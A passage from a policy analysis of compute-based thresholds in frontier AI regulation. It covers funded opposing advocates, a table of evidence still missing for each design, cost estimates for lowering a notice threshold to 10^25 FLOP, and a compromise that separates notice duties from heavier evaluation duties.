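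Trade associations and safety nonprofits already act as unofficial advocates in threshold disputes, but they are not equally able to find evidence, because a company can search its own training records and a nonprofit can't. Advocates can also hide evidence that hurts their case. To come closer to a model with evenly matched advocates, a regulator would have to fund the weaker side and give it confidential access to company records. Companies would probably resist this more than an ordinary consultation.

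### What nobody has tested

Most of the case for these designs rests on reasoning or on experience in other industries. Each design has a gap in its evidence that better data could fill.

| Design | Evidence still missing |
|---|---|
| Compute as a trigger only | How many dangerous models fall below the threshold |
| Compute joined to revenue or spending | Whether developers rearrange their accounts to escape |
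| Regulation of the developer | Results from a frontier AI law that uses spending alone |
| Power to update | Whether officials act before a threshold becomes outdated |
| Right to rebut | How often companies succeed, and which ones |
| Confidential notice | Whether companies reveal more to a body that can't punish them |
| Accredited verification | Whether auditors find problems that developers missed or hid |
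| Mixed panels | Whether disclosed interests change how officials use advice |
| Opposed advocates | Any trial in setting an AI threshold |

### Negotiating the threshold and the duty together

A low threshold costs little if crossing it only means filling in a form. Suppose 200 models exceed 10^25 FLOP and 100 of those exceed 10^26, which is within the ranges forecast for 2028. Lowering the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 would then cover 100 more models. If each requires only a notice that takes 20 hours at $150 an hour, the change costs developers $300,000 in total. If each also requires a $2 million evaluation, the change costs about $200 million.

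Existing laws don't use this difference. In the EU, 10^25 FLOP triggers both the notice and the heavier duties, so a government that wants to spare local firms the duties has to argue for fewer notices too. The Commission probably couldn't separate them by delegated act, because Article 52 ties the notice to the same condition as the classification. The three states limit the heavier duties to large companies, but they don't routinely collect compute figures from anyone.

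A compromise could require notice at 10^25 and apply the heavier duties only to models above a higher threshold or those the regulator selects after an initial review. All four invented developers would file a notice, and the regulator would learn about the frontier lab's efficient model without making the startup pay for an evaluation. The notices would also give officials the compute data they need to update the higher threshold.

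Startups might still object that a light duty can be expanded later. Legislators could address this by requiring a new vote before adding other duties at the lower threshold. Lost secrecy is harder to reduce, because a short form can reveal a company's plans as fully as a long one. A small developer might reasonably accept a duty to give notice at 10^25 only if it could file after training starts, or if the law limited who could read the form.
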